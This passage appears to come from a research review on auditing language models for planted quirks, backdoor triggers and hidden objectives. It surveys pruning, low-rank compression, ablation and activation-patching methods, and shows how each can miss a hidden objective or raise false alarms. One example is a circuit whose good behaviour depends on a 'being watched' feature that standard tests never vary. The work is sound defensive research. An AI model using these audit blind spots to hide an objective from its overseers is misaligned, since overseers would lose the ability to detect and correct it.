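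How the quirk entered the model mattered more. In the most realistic method, the researchers altered some of the preference data (pairs of responses, one marked as better) that OLMo's developers had used in its normal training, so the model learned the quirk along with its other habits. The oracle identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. The researchers also trained new models, from a different starting model, on the ordinary outputs of the quirky ones. The oracle's average success rate on these new models was 16.3%, and only 5.6% when the quirky model had learned its quirk from preference data.

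However, more realistic models are not always harder to read. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Careless training can damage a model so much that a tool fails to detect its quirk. In the researchers' own medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. A planted racial bias was easier to detect in models that were better at medicine, while a planted gender bias was harder to detect in models that were better at conversation. These findings are all correlational. The researchers also advise against mixing in chat data, which made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons.

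An objective that arose in ordinary training would probably be harder to find than most planted ones. Its weight changes would be mixed with those from everything else the model learned at that stage, and if it arose in pretraining there would be no earlier model to subtract. Ordinary weight changes can still be interpreted to some extent. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to three public chatbots and had a language model describe the text that most activated each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of about 1,100 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen also used emoji more often, in 50% of suitable replies compared with 26% and 6% for the others. But this habit was not hidden, and it appeared throughout the million conversations they searched. They note that the search cannot find a trigger that the conversations do not contain.

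### Pruning whole models

Without an earlier model, an auditor can only compress the weights as a whole. A planted behaviour may occupy a small part of the network while general ability is spread widely, in which case deleting the right weights would remove the behaviour first. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on models with planted triggers, using five pruning methods and removing up to 90% of the chosen parts.

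Pruning looked encouraging against triggers that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The behaviour appeared in about 21% of triggered responses before pruning, about 10% after removing half the attention heads, and about 7% after removing half the MLP layers. The pruned models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because guessing scores 25% on MMLU. The models' scores fell from about 58% to between 43 and 45%, so they kept only 55 to 61% of their accuracy above chance. Removing attention heads left the planted behaviour at 48% of its original frequency, and removing MLP layers left it at 33%. Pruning therefore weakened the behaviour more than it weakened general knowledge, but only modestly when attention heads were removed.

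Triggers that make a model's tone negative showed no such advantage. At 50% pruning, negative responses fell from 46% to about 26%, or 57% of their original frequency, while the models kept about 58% of their above-chance accuracy. At 90% pruning, MMLU fell to chance and negative responses rose to between 61 and 81%. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the behaviour persisting and sometimes growing as the model degrades. A simpler possibility is that the language model judging the tone rated broken text as negative. Comparing these results with responses to untriggered prompts at the same level of pruning could check this.

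A pruned model can also retain a behaviour that no longer shows in its answers. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions in nine languages and kept those it answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. They then set half its weights to zero. On 12% of the English questions, 39% of the Swahili ones and 50% of the Bengali ones, the pruned model still picked the right option but could no longer give the answer in its own words.

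In these cases the correct answer was usually close to the top. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 tokens, but a model that always outputs its most likely token misses anything ranked lower than first. On a fixed set of questions, pruning lowered ordinary accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance of finding the right answer among ten random samples only fell from 57.0% to 56.3%. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer too. An auditor who prunes a model and sees a suspicious behaviour disappear should therefore sample many responses before concluding that it is gone.

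Pruning can also produce behavior that resembles sabotage. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 and examined the circuit of 26 attention heads that completes sentences with the right name. In one version, they removed 30% of the MLP neurons but left every attention head in place. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. One of the heads that copies the right name now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. Someone who didn't know the model had been pruned might suspect it had been trained to give wrong answers.

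Standard scores did not reveal this model's unusual problem. Its perplexity was 74.6, much worse than the intact model's 11.5 but better than the 140.1 of a model with 30% of its heads removed at random. Yet the model with the missing heads got the name right twice as often. The cause of this reversal is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, although they describe a method that removes the smallest.

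### Low-rank copies that add steps

Low-rank compression provides the clearest case of a model that passes standard checks but shows a new behaviour. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) applied SVD to the weights, rather than to a change in them, and dropped the weakest components. They then gave each model two written procedures, asked it to list the steps of one, and counted the listed steps that did not belong to that procedure, including any from the other one.

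A lightly compressed Mistral-7B had a perplexity 7% above the original's, well within the 15% that Kennedy and Kennedy treat as the usual limit, but it listed 1.73 more wrong steps per question than the original. A pruned version with a perplexity 18% above the original's listed no more wrong steps than the original.

Of the three models, only Mistral clearly passed the perplexity check and failed the procedure test, so the result is less general than suggested. On Qwen3-8B, low-rank compression added 0.21 steps, but it also raised perplexity by 17%, slightly over the limit. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caused no clear increase in steps within the limit. When it raised perplexity by 29%, it added 1.29 steps, while pruning to the same perplexity added only 0.07. Low-rank compression did more harm than comparable pruning in all three models.

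They attribute the difference to how structured the error is, since pruning scatters small errors through a matrix while SVD removes whole directions. To detect the problem without running the model, they measure the overall size of the error and the share of the squared error in its eight strongest directions. Their two thresholds correctly classify all six labelled versions of Mistral and Llama. But the shares are close together, at 0.8 to 0.9% for SVD and 0.5 to 0.6% for pruning, and the thresholds have not yet been tested on models outside the set used to choose them.

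### When a compressed model is evidence about the original

A truncated or pruned model is a new model, so findings about its behaviour apply to the original only if something connects the two. The best connection is to reproduce the behaviour in the original. When the rank-one flatterer produces a confession that it favours people with certain affiliations, the auditor can give the full model the same piece of work twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as someone else. A difference in the feedback would be evidence about the full model, regardless of where the auditor got the idea for the test.

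Sometimes the auditor cannot reproduce the behaviour, for example because it needs an unknown trigger. The auditor could then apply the same truncation to several harmless fine-tunes of the same original model to measure how often truncation produces false confessions. This control matters because honesty steering produced many false confessions on AuditBench. The rank-truncation experiment counted a run as successful if any of ten guesses was right, so it doesn't show how many false leads an auditor would have to follow.

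If the compressed model shows nothing suspicious, the auditor has learned little about the original, because compression may have removed the objective or made the answers that reveal it slightly less likely than the model's top answers. A developer who audits a full model and then releases a compressed version would need to audit the compressed version too, since compression can restore unlearned knowledge or add faults.

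## What sufficiency tests by ablation miss

An auditor who works with a reduced model relies on retention and ablation tests, and both can mislead. Some errors make an honest model look suspicious, and others let a hidden objective go unnoticed.

### Redundant copies

Suppose a model stores its verdict on a syllogism in two attention heads, A and B. Each outputs 1 if the argument is valid and 0 if it is not, and a later neuron takes the larger value:

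$$y = \max(A, B).$$

Setting either head A or head B to 0 while keeping the other leaves every answer unchanged, so a minimal circuit needs only one of them. An auditor who ablated the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Two redundant components form an OR gate, because either one is enough to produce the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the direction of a test determines what it can find. Most circuit searches start from a normal run and corrupt connections. They can recover all of an AND gate, where the output needs both inputs, but not all of an OR gate. Searches that start from a corrupted run and restore connections find both inputs of an OR gate, because restoring either one brings the answer back, but they miss part of an AND gate. An auditor who suspects redundancy therefore needs to search in both directions.

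The type of error depends on what the model has duplicated. If it stores the answer to the task twice, the spare copy ends up in the remainder and may cause a false alarm. If it stores a sabotage signal twice, an auditor who ablates one copy will see the sabotage continue and may wrongly clear that copy.

Language models compensate for missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage spare capacity. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads across the full range of training text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts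 and sometimes overshot the original effect, so an auditor can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is the best-studied example. Three of its attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads identified in earlier research increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The remaining margin of about 1.7 means that other parts of the model must also support the right answer.

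Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact model may be unable to tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their solution is to remove a known set of components $S$ and measure how much more every other component $u$ then matters:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when $u$ is ablated. In the name circuit, this score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the original three heads in particular.

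The evidence is weaker elsewhere. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the growth score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The growth score is still probably the best available check for redundancy, and it suits an audit because the auditor could remove the task part and then measure which remaining components matter more for the task than before. Those components are likely to be spare copies, so excluding them would leave a shorter list of candidates for off-task computation.

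It is unclear how much redundancy an auditor should expect. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight MLP neurons per layer to be active at a time. For 15 of 16 prompts, they found a small set of neurons (median size 12) that gave the expected next word at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. Removing the set left less than 6% of the word's probability in five cases, but more than half in four others. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", yet removing them left 90.5% of its probability.

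The three neurons in that last case look more redundant than they are if we compare only probabilities. The full model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. Without the three neurons, the probability is about 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, so the neurons contributed much of the model's confidence. An auditor who measures what survives an ablation should compare log-odds or logits as well as probabilities.

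In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched directly for backup circuits and found almost none. They studied how four models choose between a person and a thing as the next word, as in "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". In each model they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two cases. They then deleted the circuit's connections and searched the rest of the model for a replacement circuit. The best replacement in any model recovered 0.04% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best replacements recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

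These results count against a compact backup, but the deletions may have disabled backups too. In three of the models, the deleted circuit contained 7% to 13% of all connections, so it could easily have included spare copies. One of the highest-scoring connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer, and any backup that depended on that layer would have failed too. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out redundancy spread across many connections. GPT-2 small appears in both this study and Gong and colleagues', so the amount of redundancy may depend on the task as well as the model.

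A behaviour can also survive ablation without a spare copy. If one neuron adds 2 to the margin for the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5, deleting the first neuron costs only 0.5. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains much of what looks like self-repair. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the models' total margin. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in these core neurons and found that the contribution of a later direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

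$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 directions oppose the answer more strongly as the core signal gets stronger, and less when an ablation removes it. The researchers chose directions that write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold for the whole model. They also tested only one task in detail, though seven heads in the name circuit followed the same pattern. If they are right, an auditor shouldn't infer from a weak ablation effect that the remainder could do the task alone.

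A separate test can show whether any task information is left outside a circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the full model's scores from prompt to prompt. They found this relationship for three of four published circuits from trained transformers, the exception being a circuit that continues repeated text. An auditor can use the test to detect that a circuit is incomplete, but not to locate the missing information.

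### Rare inputs hidden by averages

Retention tests usually average over many prompts, so a circuit can pass while failing badly on a few. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. The first is the name circuit, the second predicts which parameter a piece of Python documentation will describe next, and the third completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. For each task, they ran the circuit on 1,000 prompts and replaced all activations outside it with those from each of 1,000 other prompts. The table gives the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, in nats, over the million combinations.

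| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the full model is certain of a word, a divergence of 14.64 nats means the circuit gives that word a probability of about one in 2.3 million. Even the mean divergence for the name circuit corresponds to about one in 170, although the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name in its original evaluation. That evaluation compared only two names, whereas KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. The newer test was also harsher because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used replacement prompts with different objects and places as well as different names, while the standard dataset changes only the names.

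Many of the worst prompts for the name circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit activate only in romantic contexts, which is also how a hidden trigger could work. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects may cause unseen failures. The year circuit had no surprising failures. Its worst cases paired a late year such as 94 with a replacement prompt containing an early year such as 01, and even in the ten worst, its top answer matched the model's.

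Averaging mainly produces false all-clears, as with the rare trigger in the two-number model. The obvious check is to find the prompts with the largest divergence and work out what they have in common. This will also uncover harmless oddities, presumably including the romantic objects, so an auditor who treated every large divergence as evidence of a hidden objective would raise many false alarms.

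The paper also calculates how many random prompts an auditor needs to bound a percentile of the divergence. With 1,282 prompts, the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile that holds with 99.9% probability requires 31,236 prompts. But this bound does not limit the divergence on the remaining 0.1% of inputs. If a trigger appears in a fraction $r$ of prompts, an auditor needs about $3/r$ prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once, or about 300,000 for a trigger that appears in one in 100,000.

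More recent work replaces sampling with proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a search for circuits that provably stay close to the full model throughout a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$ around chosen inputs:

$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\|_p \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model, $f_C$ is the circuit, $\delta$ is the permitted error, and $\alpha$ is the fixed value given to everything outside the circuit. Unlike sampling, such a proof rules out rare failures near the chosen inputs. It does not cover triggers outside that region or replacement values other than $\alpha$.

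### What replaces the removed part

A network can't run with a part missing, so every ablation replaces the removed part with something else, usually zero, the part's average value, or its value on another prompt (called resampling). Ahmad and colleagues show that these replacements remove different amounts of the same signal.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one, so the midpoint $m$ is 4. If a researcher sets the neuron to $v$, the strength of the signal becomes

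$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the neuron's value on the matching statement minus its value on the statement being tested. A strength of 1 is normal, 0 means that the neuron no longer favours either answer, and −1 is the signal that belongs to the opposite answer.

| Replacement value | Signal on the true statement | Signal on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the average of the pair) | 0 | 0 |
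| 3 (resampled from a false statement) | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 |

Setting this neuron to zero pushes the model strongly towards "false" on both statements instead of removing the neuron's signal. This damages one answer and reinforces the other. Replacing the neuron's value with its average works better here, but can fail when a pair's values are close together. For example, if another pair has values of 4.6 and 4.4 and the dataset average is 4, mean ablation gives the first statement a signal of −5.

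An unsuitable replacement can cause a false alarm. If an auditor sets a harmless part of the remainder to zero and the answers change, that part may appear to have a hidden influence on the task. Resampling avoids unnatural values for each part by using activations from another prompt, but it also brings in information from that prompt. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the replacement activations came from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the word wasn't in the prompt it was completing.

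Researchers can limit this interference by resampling from a prompt that differs in one detail. Shi and colleagues give the example of changing 1973 to 1901 in the sentence about the war. The test then covers only that detail, because whatever the two prompts share stays the same after the replacement.

Mean ablation and resampling don't change a feature that never varies in the reference data, because both set it to the value it already had. A circuit that depends on the feature therefore passes the retention test even when it omits the feature.

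This leads the auditor to wrongly clear the model if the feature represents a condition for good behaviour, such as being watched. The auditor would never learn that the good answers depended on that feature. Zero ablation could expose the dependence, but the auditor would then have to distinguish it from the other damage that zeroing causes.

The result also depends on the reference data. Kean and Boix-Adsera took their averages from neutral text, not from logic problems. Their ablation therefore changes a feature that is on in every logic problem but usually off in neutral text, and the search has to keep that feature if the later layers need it. The test would still miss a feature that is constant across both kinds of text. The best check is to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement values, including values from prompts where the suspected condition differs. If the result depends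 on the replacement, the auditor should treat the question as open.

### Several circuits that pass the same test

Redundancy also means that a task probably has more than one minimal circuit. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness*, the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one input from each OR gate, and it can be any of that gate's inputs. Ten OR gates with two inputs each would therefore give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small circuits that all pass the retention test.

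A more thorough search would not solve this problem, because Méloux and colleagues found more than one valid explanation in every case, even with a complete list of candidates. They also discuss requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. The main danger for an auditor is a false all-clear, because a search may return the circuit that lacks the hidden objective, as in the two-number model. Searching from many random starts reduces this risk.

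Different circuits can also cause false alarms. An auditor who finds one circuit on prompts that mention a certain company and another on prompts that don't can't safely conclude that the model treats the company specially. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models. Given a sequence such as "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model has to predict "D". The researchers kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four bands, based on how common they were in the training data, plus a mixed control.

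The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But connections found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the model represented the information the same way across bands. Repeated searches returned different circuits even within one band. The researchers conclude that each search returned one of several interchangeable circuits for the same mechanism. The circuit found for a company with a rare name could therefore be larger even if the model handled that company normally.

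A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a real one, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same analysis correctly found that the two rules' circuits did different things. On the copying task, however, the analysis could not reliably detect differences in accuracy smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also did not examine individual features inside a component, where a small planted behaviour might be.

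An auditor can use the same check by running each circuit on the other condition's prompts before treating a structural difference as meaningful. The circuit must include only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, but doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in these experiments. This could falsely reassure the auditor by making an inadequate circuit look sufficient.

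Bayat Makou and colleagues also suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is a sensible way to find a stable mechanism for the task, but it could discard connections that serve a hidden objective. A connection that matters only on a few unusual prompts might appear in only one run, so an auditor should also examine the rejected connections.

A search can even find a part that does something the whole model does not. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for subsets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best subset's token-by-token prediction errors had a correlation of 0.987 with those of this rule, compared with 0.632 for the full model. They also found such subsets in networks with random, untrained weights, though the match was worse.

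Removing the subsets from trained models severely damaged the models' predictions, so in those models the subsets were more than a product of the search. But an auditor who found a set of weights sufficient for some bad behaviour would not know whether the full model ever behaves that way. Running the same search on a control model without the behaviour would show how easily the search itself can produce that behaviour.

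## When a learned subspace produces an effect of its own

A search can return a set of weights that does something the full model does not, and a search for directions in a model's activations can go wrong in the same way. If researchers choose a direction because changing it changes the output, they may find one that has this effect even though the model never uses it. An auditor who trusted such a direction could report an objective the model does not have.

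### Patching one direction at a time

Activation patching tests what a component of a network does by copying its activation from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the first prompt, saves one component's activation, and runs the second prompt with that component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", later layers must be using information about the landmark from that component.

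A patch can also copy a single direction $v$ of unit length. If the component's activation is $h_A$ on the first prompt and $h_B$ on the second, the patched activation is

$$h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ keeps its value from the second prompt.

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. Researchers using DAS propose a variable that the model might compute and work out what the model should output if that variable took its value from the other prompt. They then freeze the model and train the direction until the patched model gives those outputs. The usual loss, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still uses, is cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the desired answer.

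The standard score is the share of patches that produce the predicted output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score as evidence that the model implements the proposed variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that DAS makes a similar assumption by treating a low loss as sufficient evidence.

### A direction that works without being used

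*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail. For a patch to work, the direction must have different values on the two prompts and must affect later layers. A mixture of two directions can meet both conditions even if neither does alone. One direction differs between the prompts but does not affect later layers, so it is called causally disconnected. The other, called dormant, would affect later layers if its value changed, but its value is the same on every prompt.

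A component with two numbers, $(x, y)$, is enough to show the effect. Suppose it adds $3y$ to the log-odds of some answer, and its activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B. Then $x$ is disconnected, $y$ is dormant, and the component contributes nothing on either prompt. Now patch from A into B along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two projections are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

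$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The component now adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Copying $x$ alone, $y$ alone or the whole activation would have added nothing.

Training a subspace to produce the largest effect tends to find such mixtures. If the prompts differ by $\delta$ along the disconnected direction, and $v$ lies at an angle $\alpha$ from it towards the dormant one, the patch moves the activation by $\delta \cos\alpha \sin\alpha$ along the dormant direction. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, where $v$ mixes the two directions equally.

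The researchers found a real case in the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The model partly relies on whether the repeated name came first or second, so they patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful patch makes the model favour the wrong name. They used DAS to learn one direction in the eighth layer's MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that MLP unimportant for the task. The table shows how much of the model's margin for the right name (its logit difference) each patch removed.

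| What the researchers copied | Margin removed | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The learned MLP direction removed nearly half the margin, while copying the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect later computation. A disconnected part of the learned direction could lie in these dimensions.

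The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the result. The MLP does not need to have learned anything about the task either. The effect was even larger when Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

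### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In the two-number example, patching along the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, subtracts 3 from the log-odds. Another possible explanation, then, is that the component contains two real signals that cancel out, and the patch merely separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible, but think it unlikely that so many layers would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

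Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and describe these effects as facts about distributed representations. They object, among other things, to the test of removing a direction's disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues had built a toy network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is just $x$. The third number seems to explain how the network copies its input. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. But if the disconnected part is removed first, the output is only 1.8. The explanation therefore fails the test, even though both sides consider it sound.

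Wu and colleagues also regard a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything, because they routinely get much higher rates in their own work. They add that the margin can exaggerate small changes. If the model's probability for the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the patch would have removed about half the margin without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three components with this effect would together reverse the answer.

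Wu and colleagues are right that the disconnected-part test is unreliable, but the comparison with the whole MLP does not depend on that test. An auditor wants to know what the model does on its own inputs, and on these inputs the MLP did not push the model towards the wrong name. It matters less to the auditor whether the learned direction reveals unused structure or is an illusion.

### When a part exceeds the whole

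Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the log-odds, which shows how strongly the output responds to each direction. To first order, meaning that the network is treated as linear over the size of the patch, copying a direction $d$ has the effect

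$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

For any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top \Delta$, the effect of copying everything. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back, as the −3 does in the two-number example. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^\top \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right),$$

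and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. In the example, $w = (0, 3)$ and $\Delta = (2, 0)$, so the maximum is 3 even though the whole patch has no effect.

A loss that rewards larger effects pulls the learned direction towards this maximum. To measure how far it moves, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions with several losses in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks such as grammatical agreement, sentiment and factual recall. They began with the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt.

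When trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When the researchers started from the same initial directions but instead penalised the squared difference between the two effects, the learned direction's effect was typically within about 3% of the whole activation's. The excess therefore came mainly from the cross-entropy loss.

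A hidden second feature could also have cancelled part of the whole activation's effect, making it look weak. In some of the agreement tasks, for example, the paired sentences changed both the noun and whether it was singular or plural. The researchers rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, and the subspace learned with cross-entropy still had a larger effect than the whole activation in all 84 combinations tested.

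Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy also had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six small models, where a location is one region of a sentence at one layer. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt. About three quarters of their combined size depended on changes in later attention, so a patch can make the model attend to a place it would otherwise have largely ignored.

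A subspace trained to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt still had too large an effect inside the network, because one location normally accounts for only part of the effect of replacing the prompt. Training the subspace to match the effect of the whole activation at the same location brought the two effects close together.

### Using the whole activation as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report every learned effect beside the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, which they call whole-state patching. It involves no training, so no loss can inflate it. Their procedure has three steps:

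1. Copy the whole activation, alone and together with one other region of the sentence, and measure the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective rather than counting it as stronger evidence.
3. If the reference effect is not reliably above zero, do not conclude from the learned effect that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the patch with later attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. In a movie review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the learned direction at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 86% of the effect of replacing the prompt. Patching the whole activation produced about 10%, and holding attention fixed removed 89% of the learned direction's effect.

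The reference can miss an effect that needs three or more regions together. It also measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot show that a direction with an effect of the right size is the one the model uses. In the toy network, for example, patching the mixture of the first two numbers from the run with 5 into the run with 1 gives exactly 5, the same as copying everything, even though the mixture is illusory by Makelov and colleagues' account.

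### What carries over to retention tests

These experiments copied activations between prompts, whereas Kean and Boix-Adsera keep a subspace and set everything else to its average. Keeping a subspace this way is equivalent to starting from the average activation and patching in the prompt's activation along the retained directions, so the additive rule applies to first order here too.

Their search is less likely to inflate effects, because its KL loss penalises any departure from the model's own output, including overconfidence. They also project every token's activation in the layer, and before projection those activations together produce exactly the full model's output.

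The losses favor different directions in the earlier two-number model, whose output logit is $a + 3t$. The activation varies along $(1, 0)$ on task prompts, and the output responds to $(1, 3)$. Rewarding high probability on the correct answer selected $(1, 0.72)$, which lies halfway in angle between them. Projecting the activation onto this direction roughly doubles the logit, whereas projecting onto $(1, 0)$ or $(1, 3)$ leaves it unchanged and so matches the model's own output.

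But a subspace can still produce the right effect through a different mechanism from the one the full model uses. When $a$ is 1, projecting the activation onto $(1, 3)$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.1, 0.3)$. The logit is still 1, but 0.9 of it now comes from the trigger coordinate $t$, which is 0 on every task prompt in the full model. An ablation test would not reveal this problem. Removing $(1, 3)$ leaves $(0.9, -0.3)$, which gives a logit of 0, so the direction appears both sufficient and necessary. To first order this always happens, because if the retained part accounts for the whole effect, the rest must have a net effect of zero.

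Nobody has tested whether the logic subspaces in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B depend on dormant directions in this way. The closest evidence comes from *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, which proposes a version of DAS that matches output distributions instead of maximising a probability. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained patches with its loss. Just before the output, the patches' median effect in each model was 0.91 to 1.06 times that of the whole activation. Inside the network, however, they changed the output at 3,720 locations where the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Those patches covered one location at a time and were meant to reproduce the output of a different prompt, so the result may not apply to a projection of a whole layer.

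The first-order rule may also be unreliable when a projection moves activations a long way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions push activations outside their natural range. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Keeping only two of 4,096 dimensions is a drastic intervention, so an auditor should check whether it creates activity along directions that are inactive in the full model on the same prompts.

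### Finding an objective that is not there

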